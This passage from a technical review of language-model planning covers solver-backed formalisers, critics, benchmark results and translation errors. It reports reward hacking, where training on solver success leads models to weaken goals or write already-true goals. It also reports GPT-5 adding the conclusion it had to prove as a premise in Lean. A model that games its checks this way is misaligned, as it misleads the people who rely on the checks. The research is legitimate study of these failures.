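This may be because a larger Blocksworld problem has more objects but the same rules, while a larger schedule has more constraints to translate. In Blocksworld, a sentence like "block 8 is on top of block 35" becomes `(on block8 block35)`, and the model can repeat this step hundreds of times without having to translate any new rules.

This can't be the whole explanation. The trips in Natural Plan have only four kinds of constraint: total length, flights, the length of each stay and fixed dates. A trip with ten cities has more constraints than a trip with three, but no new kinds. The kitchen schedules in the previous section also had many separate constraints, and most models still encoded even the longest schedules reliably for CP-SAT.

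Who writes the rules seems to matter more. Jiang and colleagues supplied a correct domain file, and CP-SAT has built-in ways to express durations and order. The models in Amonkar and colleagues' test had to work out how to represent a trip themselves, including the double counting of flight days. CoPE's results also suggest this, since adding one rule often halved the success rate even when the number of blocks stayed the same.

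The choice of model may also explain part of the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models Amonkar and colleagues tested. A cleaner experiment would give the same models a finished encoding of the trip rules and have them fill in only the cities, dates and flights.

### Checking drafts with external critics

A system can also combine a direct planner with formal checks instead of a solver. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that the language model drafts a plan and external *critics* check it. A critic is usually a program that checks one kind of constraint. If any critic finds a problem, the model is told what it is and writes a new draft. The loop ends when all the critics accept the plan or the system reaches its limit.

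When a program checks a language model's plans, it can reject bad ones, but the model still has to find a good one. In Blocksworld, checking plans this way raised the model's success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. The success rate reached only about 10% when meaningless names replaced the usual ones.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to TravelPlanner with up to 10 rounds, turning the benchmark's evaluation constraints into critics. The final pass rate was 20.6%, according to a later comparison. That was about six times the baseline but far below the rate of the solver-backed system from the same year.

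The gain depended heavily on the model across all 1,600 Natural Plan trips. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports the following success rates with critics that checked the format, the length of each stay, the flights and the fixed dates.

| Model | Without critics | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 47.0% |

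A more extensive search over drafts can do much better. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a method in which the model combines and revises a population of plans, using feedback from a program that evaluates each one. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model, the method solved 95.6% of TravelPlanner requests. Using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the unsolved requests raised the rate to 100%.

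Both methods depend on formal constraints, as a solver does, but the code can be simpler. A critic checks a budget by adding up the prices in a finished plan, while an encoding has to express the total for flights and hotels that the solver hasn't chosen yet. Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models can write many of the critics themselves. But in these tests, the programs checked the same things as the benchmark, and a real traveller's request doesn't come with such a checker.

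### TravelPlanner scores in 2025 and 2026

Several other systems without a solver have come close to the formaliser's results. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip into transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. A language model makes the choices for each part within a separate decision tree. The program then checks the combined plan against constraints on the whole trip, especially the budget, and records combinations that failed.

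*TriFlow* (2025) describes a system that retrieves data, drafts a plan and refines it up to eight times. *AutoRefine* (2026) turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, rules and specialised helper agents. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues have the model state what should be true after each step and then check whether it is.

| System | Language model | Final pass rate | Help with constraints |
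|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Evolution | Gemini 1.5 Flash, then Pro | 95.6%, then 100% | a program evaluates every draft |
| Formaliser with Z3 | GPT-4 | 93.3% (98.9% with JSON form) | solver, three hand-written examples |
| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | 91.7% two-stage, 94.4% sole-planning | fixed division of the trip, shared budget check |
| TriFlow | GPT-4o | 91.1% | up to eight refinements |
| Formaliser with Z3, rerun | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0% | as above |
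| AutoRefine | – | 80.6% | skills and rules from earlier runs |
| State-Centric Decision Process | GPT-4o | 65.6% | unsuitable options removed in advance |
| ATLAS (several cooperating models) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% | – |
| LLM-Modulo | – | 20.6% | critics based on the benchmark's constraints |
| Five methods without special checks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.2–15.0% | – |

The order is rough because the models and settings differ. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues reran the formaliser as a baseline. With GPT-3.5, their own system scored 76.1% and the formaliser 75.6%, a difference of one request out of 180. TriFlow's 91.1% is below the 93.3% that Hao and colleagues reported for the formaliser on the same requests, although TriFlow is said to match or slightly exceed it.

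In the rerun, the solver-backed system returned plans for 162 requests (90%). All of these plans met the eight commonsense constraints, but nine broke a constraint that the traveller had stated. The commonsense constraints are the same for every trip, so the worked examples can supply them, but the model has to translate the traveller's own constraints anew for each request.

Jeong and colleagues' system met 97.4% of the stated constraints, partly because its environment had already removed options that broke the budget or another constraint. It was weakest on the commonsense constraints, with only 65.6% of its plans meeting all of them.

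*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes TravelPlanner as largely solved by symbolic methods. Mind Evolution reached 100% without a solver, so TravelPlanner can no longer show which approach is stronger. It can still show that models need some formal help, but the methods at the bottom of the table ran on a small, cheap model, and a strong reasoning model from 2026 might do much better alone.

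### ChinaTravel scores

*ChinaTravel* is harder because travellers can combine requirements in new ways. The benchmark expresses these requirements in a small formal language with operations for costs, distances and sets of activities, so a program can check combinations that nobody listed in advance. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues tested their system on it too, and ran the other systems themselves. The table gives final pass rates in per cent for the benchmark's three levels.

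| System | Easy | Medium | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (model alternates reasoning and tool use) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| LLM-Modulo | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| NeSy Planning (language model with symbolic solver) | 61.7 | 66.0 | 41.6 |
| Behavior Forest | 85.0 | 77.8 | 68.8 |

The solver-backed system did far better than the model alone, but Behavior Forest did better still. LLM-Modulo's plans on the easy level passed 94.5% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 3.3% of the plans passed all of them. Feedback from critics apparently left plans with just one or two mistakes. No one has independently confirmed Behavior Forest's results yet, and its creators had more reason to tune their own system than the baselines.

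### New benchmarks without a solver

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 language models that could search for data but had no solver. The benchmark has 533 solvable and 267 impossible requests, set in an invented but consistent world of flights, hotels and attractions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median model did so for 6.6%.

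GPT-5.6 failed mainly on unstated needs, such as facilities that a disabled traveller would require. It met these in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. A solver would have helped with these needs only if someone had added them to the encoding. It could have helped the weaker models, which often planned journeys that couldn't be made in the available time. The worst model made this mistake in 93.8% of cases and the best in 13.3%.

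Planning for groups is even harder. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, an agent has to ask several travellers what they want and settle conflicts between their wishes. Fewer than 12% of any model's itineraries passed all the basic checks of transport, lodging, schedule and cost.

### Time and tokens

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues also measured what the TravelPlanner systems cost to run.

| System | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens | Final pass rate |
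|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planner | 231 | 768 | 635 | 1.7% |
| PMC (several cooperating models) | 451 | 5,632 | 2,856 | 30.0% |
| Formaliser with Z3, rerun | 396 | 14,039 | 6,383 | 85.0% |
| Behavior Forest | 122 | 3,210 | 1,586 | 91.7% |

The formaliser used about four times as many tokens as Behavior Forest, probably in large part because its prompts contain long worked examples. Behavior Forest was faster because it planned the parts of the trip in parallel. When it planned them one after another, it took 428 seconds, slightly longer than the formaliser. The times may be unreliable, since 231 seconds is very long for 635 output tokens and may include waiting for the model or the data.

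A direct planner uses few tokens per attempt, but at a success rate of 1.7%, it uses about 84,000 for each valid plan, compared with 24,000 for the formaliser and 5,200 for Behavior Forest. Someone would also have to check all the plans to find the valid one.

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily produce better plans. In Qi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 used the fewest tokens per request among the top-scoring models, while several models that scored below 10% used five to seven times as many.

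### What the solver guarantees

Even a system with a high success rate can produce a wrong plan, so confirming that a particular plan is right requires checking it against formal constraints. A solver can do this, but so can other methods.

| Approach | If it returns a plan | If it returns no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planner | the plan may break any constraint | the model may simply have failed to find one |
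| Direct planner with critics | an accepted plan meets every constraint the critics check | the model may simply have failed to find one |
| Formaliser with solver | the plan meets every constraint in the encoding | an "unsatisfiable" result proves that the encoding has no solution |

A plan that correct critics have accepted is as reliable as a solver's plan for the same constraints. The solver can also prove that no plan exists or, if the encoding has an objective, that no better plan exists. Mind Evolution couldn't have shown that any of its unsolved requests were impossible, however long it searched. Such a proof can matter more than a few percentage points of success rate to a company that wants the cheapest supply chain or a traveller who needs to know whether to raise the budget.

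Language models that plan directly have been poor at recognising impossible tasks. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write a complete plan in advance. But across all models and prompting methods, the systems recognised an unsolvable task in less than 10% of attempts. Elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a simple request, with no clear gain.

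At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is small and old, and stronger models may recognise impossible requests far more often. But users would still have to trust the model's judgment. If a solver finds the encoded request unsatisfiable, users can get an unsatisfiable core from it, which shows which constraints conflict. This works only if the model wrote real constraints rather than a program that prints the model's own answer.

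## Translation errors and which of them the solver reveals

Even when a model writes real constraints, they may not be the ones the user meant. Let *I* be the set of plans the user would accept and *M* the set of plans the encoding allows. In a perfect translation, the two sets are the same. The solver works only with *M* and can't compare it with *I*, so whether anyone notices a mistake depends on how the two sets differ.

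### One wrong number, several outcomes

In the small trip from the first section (two nights and a museum visit for at most $600), only the morning flight with the outer hotel meets the stated constraints, so *I* contains just that plan. (The next section covers requirements that travellers don't mention.) The table shows what happens if the formaliser gets the number of nights wrong, with two other cases for comparison.

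| Encoding | Plans it allows (*M*) | Acceptable plans (*I*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| misspells a variable name | – | morning/outer | error message |
| charges three nights | none | morning/outer | "unsat" |
| charges three nights, traveller doesn't want the museum | evening/outer | morning/outer, evening/central, evening/outer | "sat" and an acceptable plan |
| charges one night | morning/central, morning/outer | morning/outer | "sat" and perhaps a bad plan |
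| is correct, but the budget is $500 | none | none | "unsat" |

A misspelled name is the easiest mistake to deal with, because the program stops and usually identifies the faulty line.

An empty *M* can also indicate a translation error, but it may instead mean that the request has no solution. If the encoding charges for three nights, the cheapest trip with a morning flight appears to cost 300 + 3 × 110 = $630, so Z3 finds no plan. A traveller who had only $500 would get the same result from a correct encoding. Outside benchmarks like TravelPlanner, where every request has a solution, someone has to check whether the problem is in the request or the encoding.

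When *M* is too narrow, the solver returns an acceptable plan but may miss a better one. Without the museum, three of the four trips fit the budget. An encoding that charges for three nights allows only the evening flight with the outer hotel, at an apparent cost of $510. The plan works, so the traveller has no reason to complain, although the evening flight with the central hotel would have cost only $500. Similarly, the extra oven rule in GPT-5-mini's cake recipe made the plan nine minutes longer. If the encoding has an objective, the solver can prove that its plan is the best, but only among the plans in *M*.

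The most dangerous mistakes add bad plans to *M*. Charging one night takes only a small slip in the Z3 code:

```
hotel = If(central, 160, 110)     # should be 2 * If(central, 160, 110)
```

As in the first section, the $620 trip with the central hotel then appears to cost $460, and the good plan $410 instead of $520. Z3 may return either one with the same "sat" result. If it returns the good plan, the mistake stays in the code and may affect the next trip.

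If the encoding also has an objective that favours the central hotel, the solver is certain to return the $620 plan. Optimisation tends to make such mistakes worse, because a plan whose cost the encoding understates looks better than it is, as the coffee plan without beans did.

Extra plans in *M* can also hide that a request is impossible. No trip that includes the museum fits a $500 budget, but the one-night encoding still allows two. Real encodings may contain several mistakes, so they can exclude good plans and allow bad ones at the same time. Constraints with the wrong content, like the one-night hotel, were the most common fault in the programs that Amonkar and colleagues examined.

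### How small error rates add up

If a model has a 98% chance of translating each constraint correctly, as in the earlier illustration, its chance of translating all 20 constraints in a request correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Suppose also that half of the mistakes stop the code or leave *M* empty, and the other half produce no signal. If the model repairs every mistake that produces a signal, the share of correct encodings rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The remaining 18% still contain a mistake, but the solver's output doesn't distinguish them from the correct ones. To get 95% of the encodings right without repair, the model would need to translate each constraint correctly about 99.7% of the time.

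These numbers are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent. A model that misreads the length of a trip will probably get every constraint about nights wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer encodings are wrong than the calculation suggests.

### Planetarium and the meaning of PDDL files

To find mistakes that the solver does not reveal, researchers need a correct encoding for comparison. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark of 145,918 planning problems, each with an English description and a correct PDDL problem file. The problems come from Blocksworld, Gripper and Floor Tile, a domain in which robots paint tiles. The model receives the description and the domain file and writes the problem file.

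These results are now dated, because the models are from 2024. A PDDL parser could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Nearly three-quarters of the files with a plan were wrong. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained on examples from the benchmark, described the right problem in 34.2% of its files.

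Judging such files is difficult because many different files can describe the same problem. If red, blue and yellow are the only blocks, these two goals mean the same thing:

```
(:goal (and (on yellow blue) (on blue red)))

(:goal (and (on yellow blue) (on blue red)
            (on-table red) (clear yellow) (arm-empty)))
```

The second goal lists three more facts, but they all hold whenever the blocks form this tower. A text comparison would treat the two goals as different. If the model had written only `(on blue red)`, a planner would still find a plan, but the yellow block could end up anywhere. A test that only checks whether a plan exists would accept this incomplete goal.

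Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that compares the meaning of two files in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Edges connect each fact to its objects, with labels for the predicate, the order of the objects and whether the fact belongs to the starting state or the goal. The order distinguishes "yellow on blue" from "blue on yellow".
2. It adds to each goal all the facts that hold in every goal state reachable from the starting state. This makes the two goals above identical.
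3. It checks whether the graphs are isomorphic, which means that the program can pair their nodes so that all the edges and labels match. Object names don't matter, as long as each object plays the same role throughout.

Some descriptions, such as a request for a tower of three blocks, don't specify which objects to use. For these, the program compares the starting states and the goals separately, so a model can use any blocks for the tower.

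The researchers prove that the check accepts two files from the same domain if and only if they describe the same problem, apart from the choice of objects where the text leaves it open. The check takes 12 milliseconds on average, but they had to write special code for each of the three domains to make the second step fast. It also needs a correct file to compare against, so it can grade a model on a benchmark but can't check the translation of a new user's request.

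The 24.8% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the descriptions. The benchmark's versions of Blocksworld and Gripper don't sort objects into types, but the models often added types, probably because they had seen other versions of these domains in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. Other mistakes were more common in long problems and in those with abstract descriptions, such as "invert each individual stack", which the model had to work out block by block.

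Planetarium's figures are still in use two years later. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck for agents with formal safety guarantees. As evidence, they cite one benchmark on which 24.8–34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct. This range matches Planetarium's results for GPT-4o and the trained Gemma model, so it isn't new evidence about 2026 models.

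### Translating the goals of game testers

Newer models have done much better on a narrower task, in which the model receives the domain file and a list of objects and writes only the goal in PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 natural-language goals, most of them for testing video games. Employees of Filuta AI, where all three researchers work, wrote the goals. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files.

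Half of the goals can't be expressed in the supplied domain. One of them is to eliminate two bots within ten seconds, but the domain covers only weapons, ammunition and health. The correct response to such a goal is to explain that it can't be expressed.

| Model | Correct | Goal written although inexpressible | Refused although expressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
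| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

The percentages imply 33 mistakes. One was a syntax error, and nine were unnecessary refusals, which at least alert the user. The other 23 or so produced a well-formed goal with the wrong meaning. In 18 of these, the model wrote a goal for something the domain can't express, and in about five, it wrote the wrong goal for an expressible request. For instance, if a model left out the ten-second requirement, the planner could return a plan that takes an hour between the two bots.

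The results don't show how much models have improved since Planetarium, because these models had far less to write. The starting state comes directly from the game. An expert reviewed any goal that differed from the reference, so a valid alternative could still count as correct.

The models also often wrote goals for inexpressible requests when given an earlier version of the prompt. Balyo and colleagues reduced these errors by adding a list of reasons why a goal might not be expressible, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request. A prompt that gives the model no way to refuse would probably lead to more of these errors.

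### Repairing an encoding from solver messages

When a mistake produces feedback, the model can use it to correct the encoding. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one program checks the PDDL file for formal errors and a planner then searches for a plan. If either step fails, the model receives the resulting messages and makes a small edit, up to five times.

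In one example, a truck has to deliver a package. The model correctly declares the truck, the package, the starting point and the destination, but leaves out the fact that a road connects two of the places. The file it writes has no syntax errors, but the truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. The model can work out from the planner's messages which fact is missing and add it.

The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan. If the description mentions the road, adding it corrects a translation error. But if there is no such road, the delivery is impossible, and the same edit leads to a plan the driver can't carry out. The prompt instructs the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but no step in the loop checks that it does.

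The researchers tested four small models on 1,000 problems from 13 domains. The table shows the percentage of readable files for which the planner found a plan.

| Model | Original model | Trained on correct examples | Trained, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |

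For three of the models, training helped much more than repair. Training made GPT-OSS worse, and repair only brought the planner's success rate back to about its original level. Even after repair, the facts in the model's files overlapped less with those in the correct files, at 31.5% compared with 39.9% for the original model. All the test problems had solutions, but ordinary users' requests may not.

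### Why a solver's success is a weak training signal

Solver feedback can also be used to train a model, which saves people from writing correct encodings by hand. The simplest method is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the solver finds a plan and 0 if it doesn't. This reward depends only on whether *M* is empty, so adding bad plans to *M* never lowers it and often raises it.

A model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out constraints that make a problem hard. At the extreme, it can write a goal that is already true. In the earlier three-block puzzle, where red starts on blue, the goal `(on red blue)` requires no actions, so the planner succeeds immediately. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted.

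Jiang, Zhang and colleagues instead train the model on pairs of encodings, one correct and one deliberately altered, so that it learns to prefer the correct one. This gives the model information about meaning that a solver alone can't provide, but the method still requires correct encodings.

The researchers keep only altered files that have no plan or whose plan is much worse than the correct one. An altered file with a weaker goal may have a shorter plan, so this filter could leave out the mistakes that make a task easier.

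### Drift after repair and training

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often a solver's success is misleading. They tested the model on Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names, Logistics and Gripper. The model wrote both the domain file and the problem file. Whenever the planner found a plan, a separate program compared the encoding with a correct reference. An encoding counted as *faithful* if it had the same goal, objects, types and action rules as the reference. The program also replayed the plan under the correct rules.

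*Drift* is the share of encodings with a plan that fail this comparison:

drift = (encodings with a plan − faithful encodings) / encodings with a plan

If the planner finds a plan for 50 of 100 encodings and 40 of those are faithful, drift is 10/50, or 20%. Encodings without a plan don't affect drift, so a system with low drift may still fail often.

The table gives averages over the four domains in per cent.

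| System | Planner finds a plan | Faithful | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to six separate attempts | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five repairs | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o, up to five repairs | 54.3 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, solver's result only | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Zhang, Mao and colleagues' full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, repair without any training raised the planner's success rate by 15 percentage points and the share of faithful encodings by about 10. The other 5 points or so came from encodings that the planner could solve but that had the wrong meaning.

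The model trained by reinforcement learning on the solver's result alone had a higher success rate than Qwen2.5-7B's separate attempts, but slightly fewer of its encodings were faithful. The prompted model received examples of PDDL and the trained one didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, drift of 35.7% is what one would expect if the trained model had learned to make problems easier. The most common fault in its unfaithful encodings was a weakened goal (38.4%).

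### Three roles for one model

Zhang, Mao and colleagues' full method also uses only the solver's feedback for training, but divides the work among three roles. A single Qwen2.5-7B model fills all three roles, which share about 95% of its parameters.

- The *Actor* writes the first encoding. Its reward is 1 if the planner finds a plan, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score.
- The *Judge* gives the encoding a score between 0 and 1. It learns to predict whether the planner will find a plan.
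- The *Editor* repairs failed encodings up to five times. It earns 1 for success, minus 0.1 for each repair, so success after two repairs is worth 0.8.

The Actor and the Editor have separate rewards because, if only the final result counted, a faulty first encoding that the Editor could fix would earn as much reward as a good one.

The Actor's first encoding had a plan in 46.2% of cases, and repairs raised the rate to 70.8%. The first two repairs accounted for about 70% of this gain. Syntax and type errors disappeared first, and the remaining failures increasingly involved the rules for actions. These rules were also the largest remaining source of drift under the full method, ahead of weakened goals.

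All three roles learn from the same solver results, so it isn't obvious why this method should reduce drift. The researchers argue that sharing parameters makes it harder for the Actor to find shortcuts without also changing the Judge and the Editor. Their mathematical proof of this relies on assumptions about the training process that they don't test directly.

They also point to the Judge's scores, which averaged 0.19 for encodings without a plan, 0.48 for those with a plan but the wrong meaning, and 0.76 for faithful ones. When a faithful and an unfaithful encoding both had a plan, the Judge scored the faithful one higher about 89% of the time. This is surprising because the Judge was trained only to predict whether the planner would succeed, and a perfect predictor would give both encodings a score of 1. The Judge can therefore distinguish them only because its prediction errors favor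 faithful encodings, and further training could remove this advantage.

The results for the version without the Judge are also inconsistent. On Blocksworld with meaningless names, the researchers report a success rate of 0% in one place and 13% faithful encodings in another. They count an encoding as faithful only if it has a plan, so the two figures can't describe the same system under the same conditions. The full method's low drift is promising but needs an independent test, preferably in domains that weren't used for training.

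### Shortcuts without solver training

Models might also take shortcuts without any training on solver feedback, because a prompt pushes them to produce a result. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with logic problems instead of plans. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the premises into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and then tried to prove the conclusion. Lean checks whether a proof follows from the translated premises but, like a solver, not whether those premises match the original text.

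When the models wrote the premises and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. This suggests that drift isn't inevitable when a model writes its own formal problem.

The results changed when the models had to set the premises in one step and write the proof in another. GPT-5 added premises without justification in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these, it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove as a premise. This happened more often after failed attempts, which is also when a repair loop prompts a model to change an encoding.

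DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises between the two steps. Its mistakes were usually in the original translation, where they were harder to find. In one problem from the single-step test, it mistranslated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used to check the translations missed the error.

Comparing the two versions of the premises revealed GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations. A planning system could similarly record every constraint that changes during repair. This record would show that the model had raised a budget to make a trip possible, but it would not show an error that was in the first encoding, such as counting the price of only one night of a longer hotel stay.

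## Constraints that nobody formalised

All the mistakes in the previous section were differences between a request and its encoding. Even if the encoding matches the request exactly, the plan can be useless to the traveller, because people leave a great deal out of their requests.

### What "sat" guarantees

A plan returned by a sound solver meets every constraint in the encoding and everything those constraints imply. For any other requirement, at least one plan satisfies the encoding but breaks the requirement, and the solver may return that plan.

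A requirement can follow from the encoding without appearing in it. No line in the small trip's code requires the traveller to arrive in the morning, but the museum visit requires the morning flight, so the traveller arrives in the morning in every plan the encoding allows. A programmer can test for this by adding the negation of the requirement and running the solver again. If the result is "unsat", no allowed plan breaks the requirement, but the programmer can only test requirements they have thought of.

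Suppose the traveller uses a wheelchair and doesn't mention it. The central hotel has step-free access, but the outer one has steps at the entrance and no ramp or lift. The formaliser translates the request correctly. Z3 prints "sat" and returns the only plan that meets the request, the morning flight with the outer hotel for $520, even though the traveller can't enter that hotel.

One more line in the code would have changed the result:

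```
s.add(central)      # only the central hotel has step-free access
print(s.check())
```

Z3 now prints "unsat", because the morning flight and the central hotel together cost $620. The traveller could have paid $20 more, or skipped the museum and taken the evening flight with the central hotel for $500. The first encoding did not reveal this choice. In the previous section's terms, *M* (the plans the encoding allows) contained one plan for that encoding, and *I* (the plans the traveller would accept) was empty.

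A direct planner would probably have chosen the outer hotel too, since its prompt wouldn't have mentioned the wheelchair either. But the solver's plan comes with a proof. The proof is correct but doesn't cover step-free access, and a traveller who hears that a program has verified the plan may check it less carefully.

If the constraints in the encoding are correct but incomplete, an "unsat" result still holds, because adding the missing constraints can only remove plans from *M*. For the same reason, the lowest cost that the solver finds is still a lower limit on the cost of any acceptable plan. The cheapest trip with the museum costs $520 in the incomplete encoding, so no acceptable trip can cost less.

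Sometimes a missing constraint can't be added because the database lacks the information needed to check it. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the accommodation data in TravelPlanner covers the name, room type, price, minimum stay, review score and maximum occupancy, plus house rules about parties, smoking, young children, pets and visitors. It doesn't cover wheelchair access. A traveller who mentioned using a wheelchair would still get a plan that ignored it, unless the system reported that it had no such data. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect unsafe or incorrect information in the database.

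The same limit applies when a program checks a finished plan. *U-Define* (2026) describes a planning tool in which users define hard and soft constraints and a language model writes the plan. A second model translates the plan into the language of a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal description has given properties. The checker receives only this translation and the user's hard constraints, while another language model judges the soft ones. The paper's example request is a two-day family trip to Venice. If the family has a pushchair and nobody defines a constraint about bridges with steps, the checker will not flag a route for crossing them.

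### Why optimisation can make an omission worse

Without an objective, a solver can return any plan that satisfies the encoding, and that plan may happen to meet the unstated constraint too. If the traveller in the wheelchair doesn't want to visit the museum, three trips fit the $600 budget, and Z3 might return the one with step-free access, which combines the evening flight with the central hotel. If the encoding also minimises cost, Z3 must return the $400 trip, which combines the evening flight with the outer hotel and lacks step-free access.

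Suppose a delivery company has 16 hours of driving to assign in one day. One driver costs $20 an hour and the other $25. If the encoding has no limit on working hours, the cheapest plan gives all 16 hours to the first driver, for $320. With a limit of nine hours each, the best plan gives the first driver nine hours and the second seven, for $355. A human dispatcher would know without being told that nobody should drive for 16 hours. The first plan is $35 cheaper only because the encoding omits the limit, much as allowing negative shipments could have lowered the coffee company's costs.

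Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this effect mathematically. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the objective given to a robot mentions only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The robot's objective is also continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions.
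- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value *bᵢ*.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it reaches the best possible value, or without end if there is no best value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the earlier state wasn't final.

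Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. The human values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the objective because those are harder to measure. In the paper's run, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

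If all four attributes start at 5, their squares add up to exactly 100 and utility is 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the robot does best with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. This raises the robot's objective from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the human's utility from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the first theorem alone doesn't show harm, since the final state "may not even be suboptimal". A traveller who cares only slightly about the view from the room might gladly accept the worst view for a lower price. Their second theorem does show harm if, for every level of utility, the possible states that give the human at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Optimisation will then push the human's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. They also prove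 the converse, so without this condition there is no such general guarantee.

Travel planning meets these assumptions only in part. Many variables have just a few values, which limits how bad a hotel can be. The theorem also assumes that the objective and the omitted constraint compete for the same resources. If hotels with step-free access cost no more than others, minimising cost wouldn't push the solver towards the ones with steps. An objective can even help by coincidence, as when the hotel a traveller prefers for its central location also has step-free access. The theorem is most relevant to supply chains and staff rotas, where an encoding has many adjustable quantities and every hour of rest or unit of spare stock costs money.

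Even an objective that mentions every attribute may not be safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent whose objective includes every attribute humans care about, and finds conditions under which an imperfect objective can lead to catastrophe. These results show what can happen, but not how often an ordinary planning objective would go wrong. They suggest that a company could include both cost and rest in its objective and still get a terrible rota if it weighs them badly.

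### Why the list of conditions has no natural end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued that it is impractical for designers to write down in advance every condition an action depends on, even when the action is simple. This difficulty became known as the *qualification problem*. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars, the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and someone can always think of another condition.

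The wheelchair user's trip has the same difficulty. Requiring the hotel to have a step-free entrance doesn't help if the lift is out of order or the bathroom door is too narrow. It also doesn't ensure that the taxi from the airport can take the wheelchair, that the museum has a step-free entrance, or that the wheelchair's battery meets any rules the airline has.

McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing unusual stands in the way unless there is information to the contrary. People plan like this too, and they revise the plan when they learn of an obstacle. Planning languages already make a simple version of this assumption. PDDL counts missing facts as false, so a planner treats a lift as working unless the file lists it as broken. This keeps the file short, but the planner can't distinguish a lift that works from one that nobody has checked.

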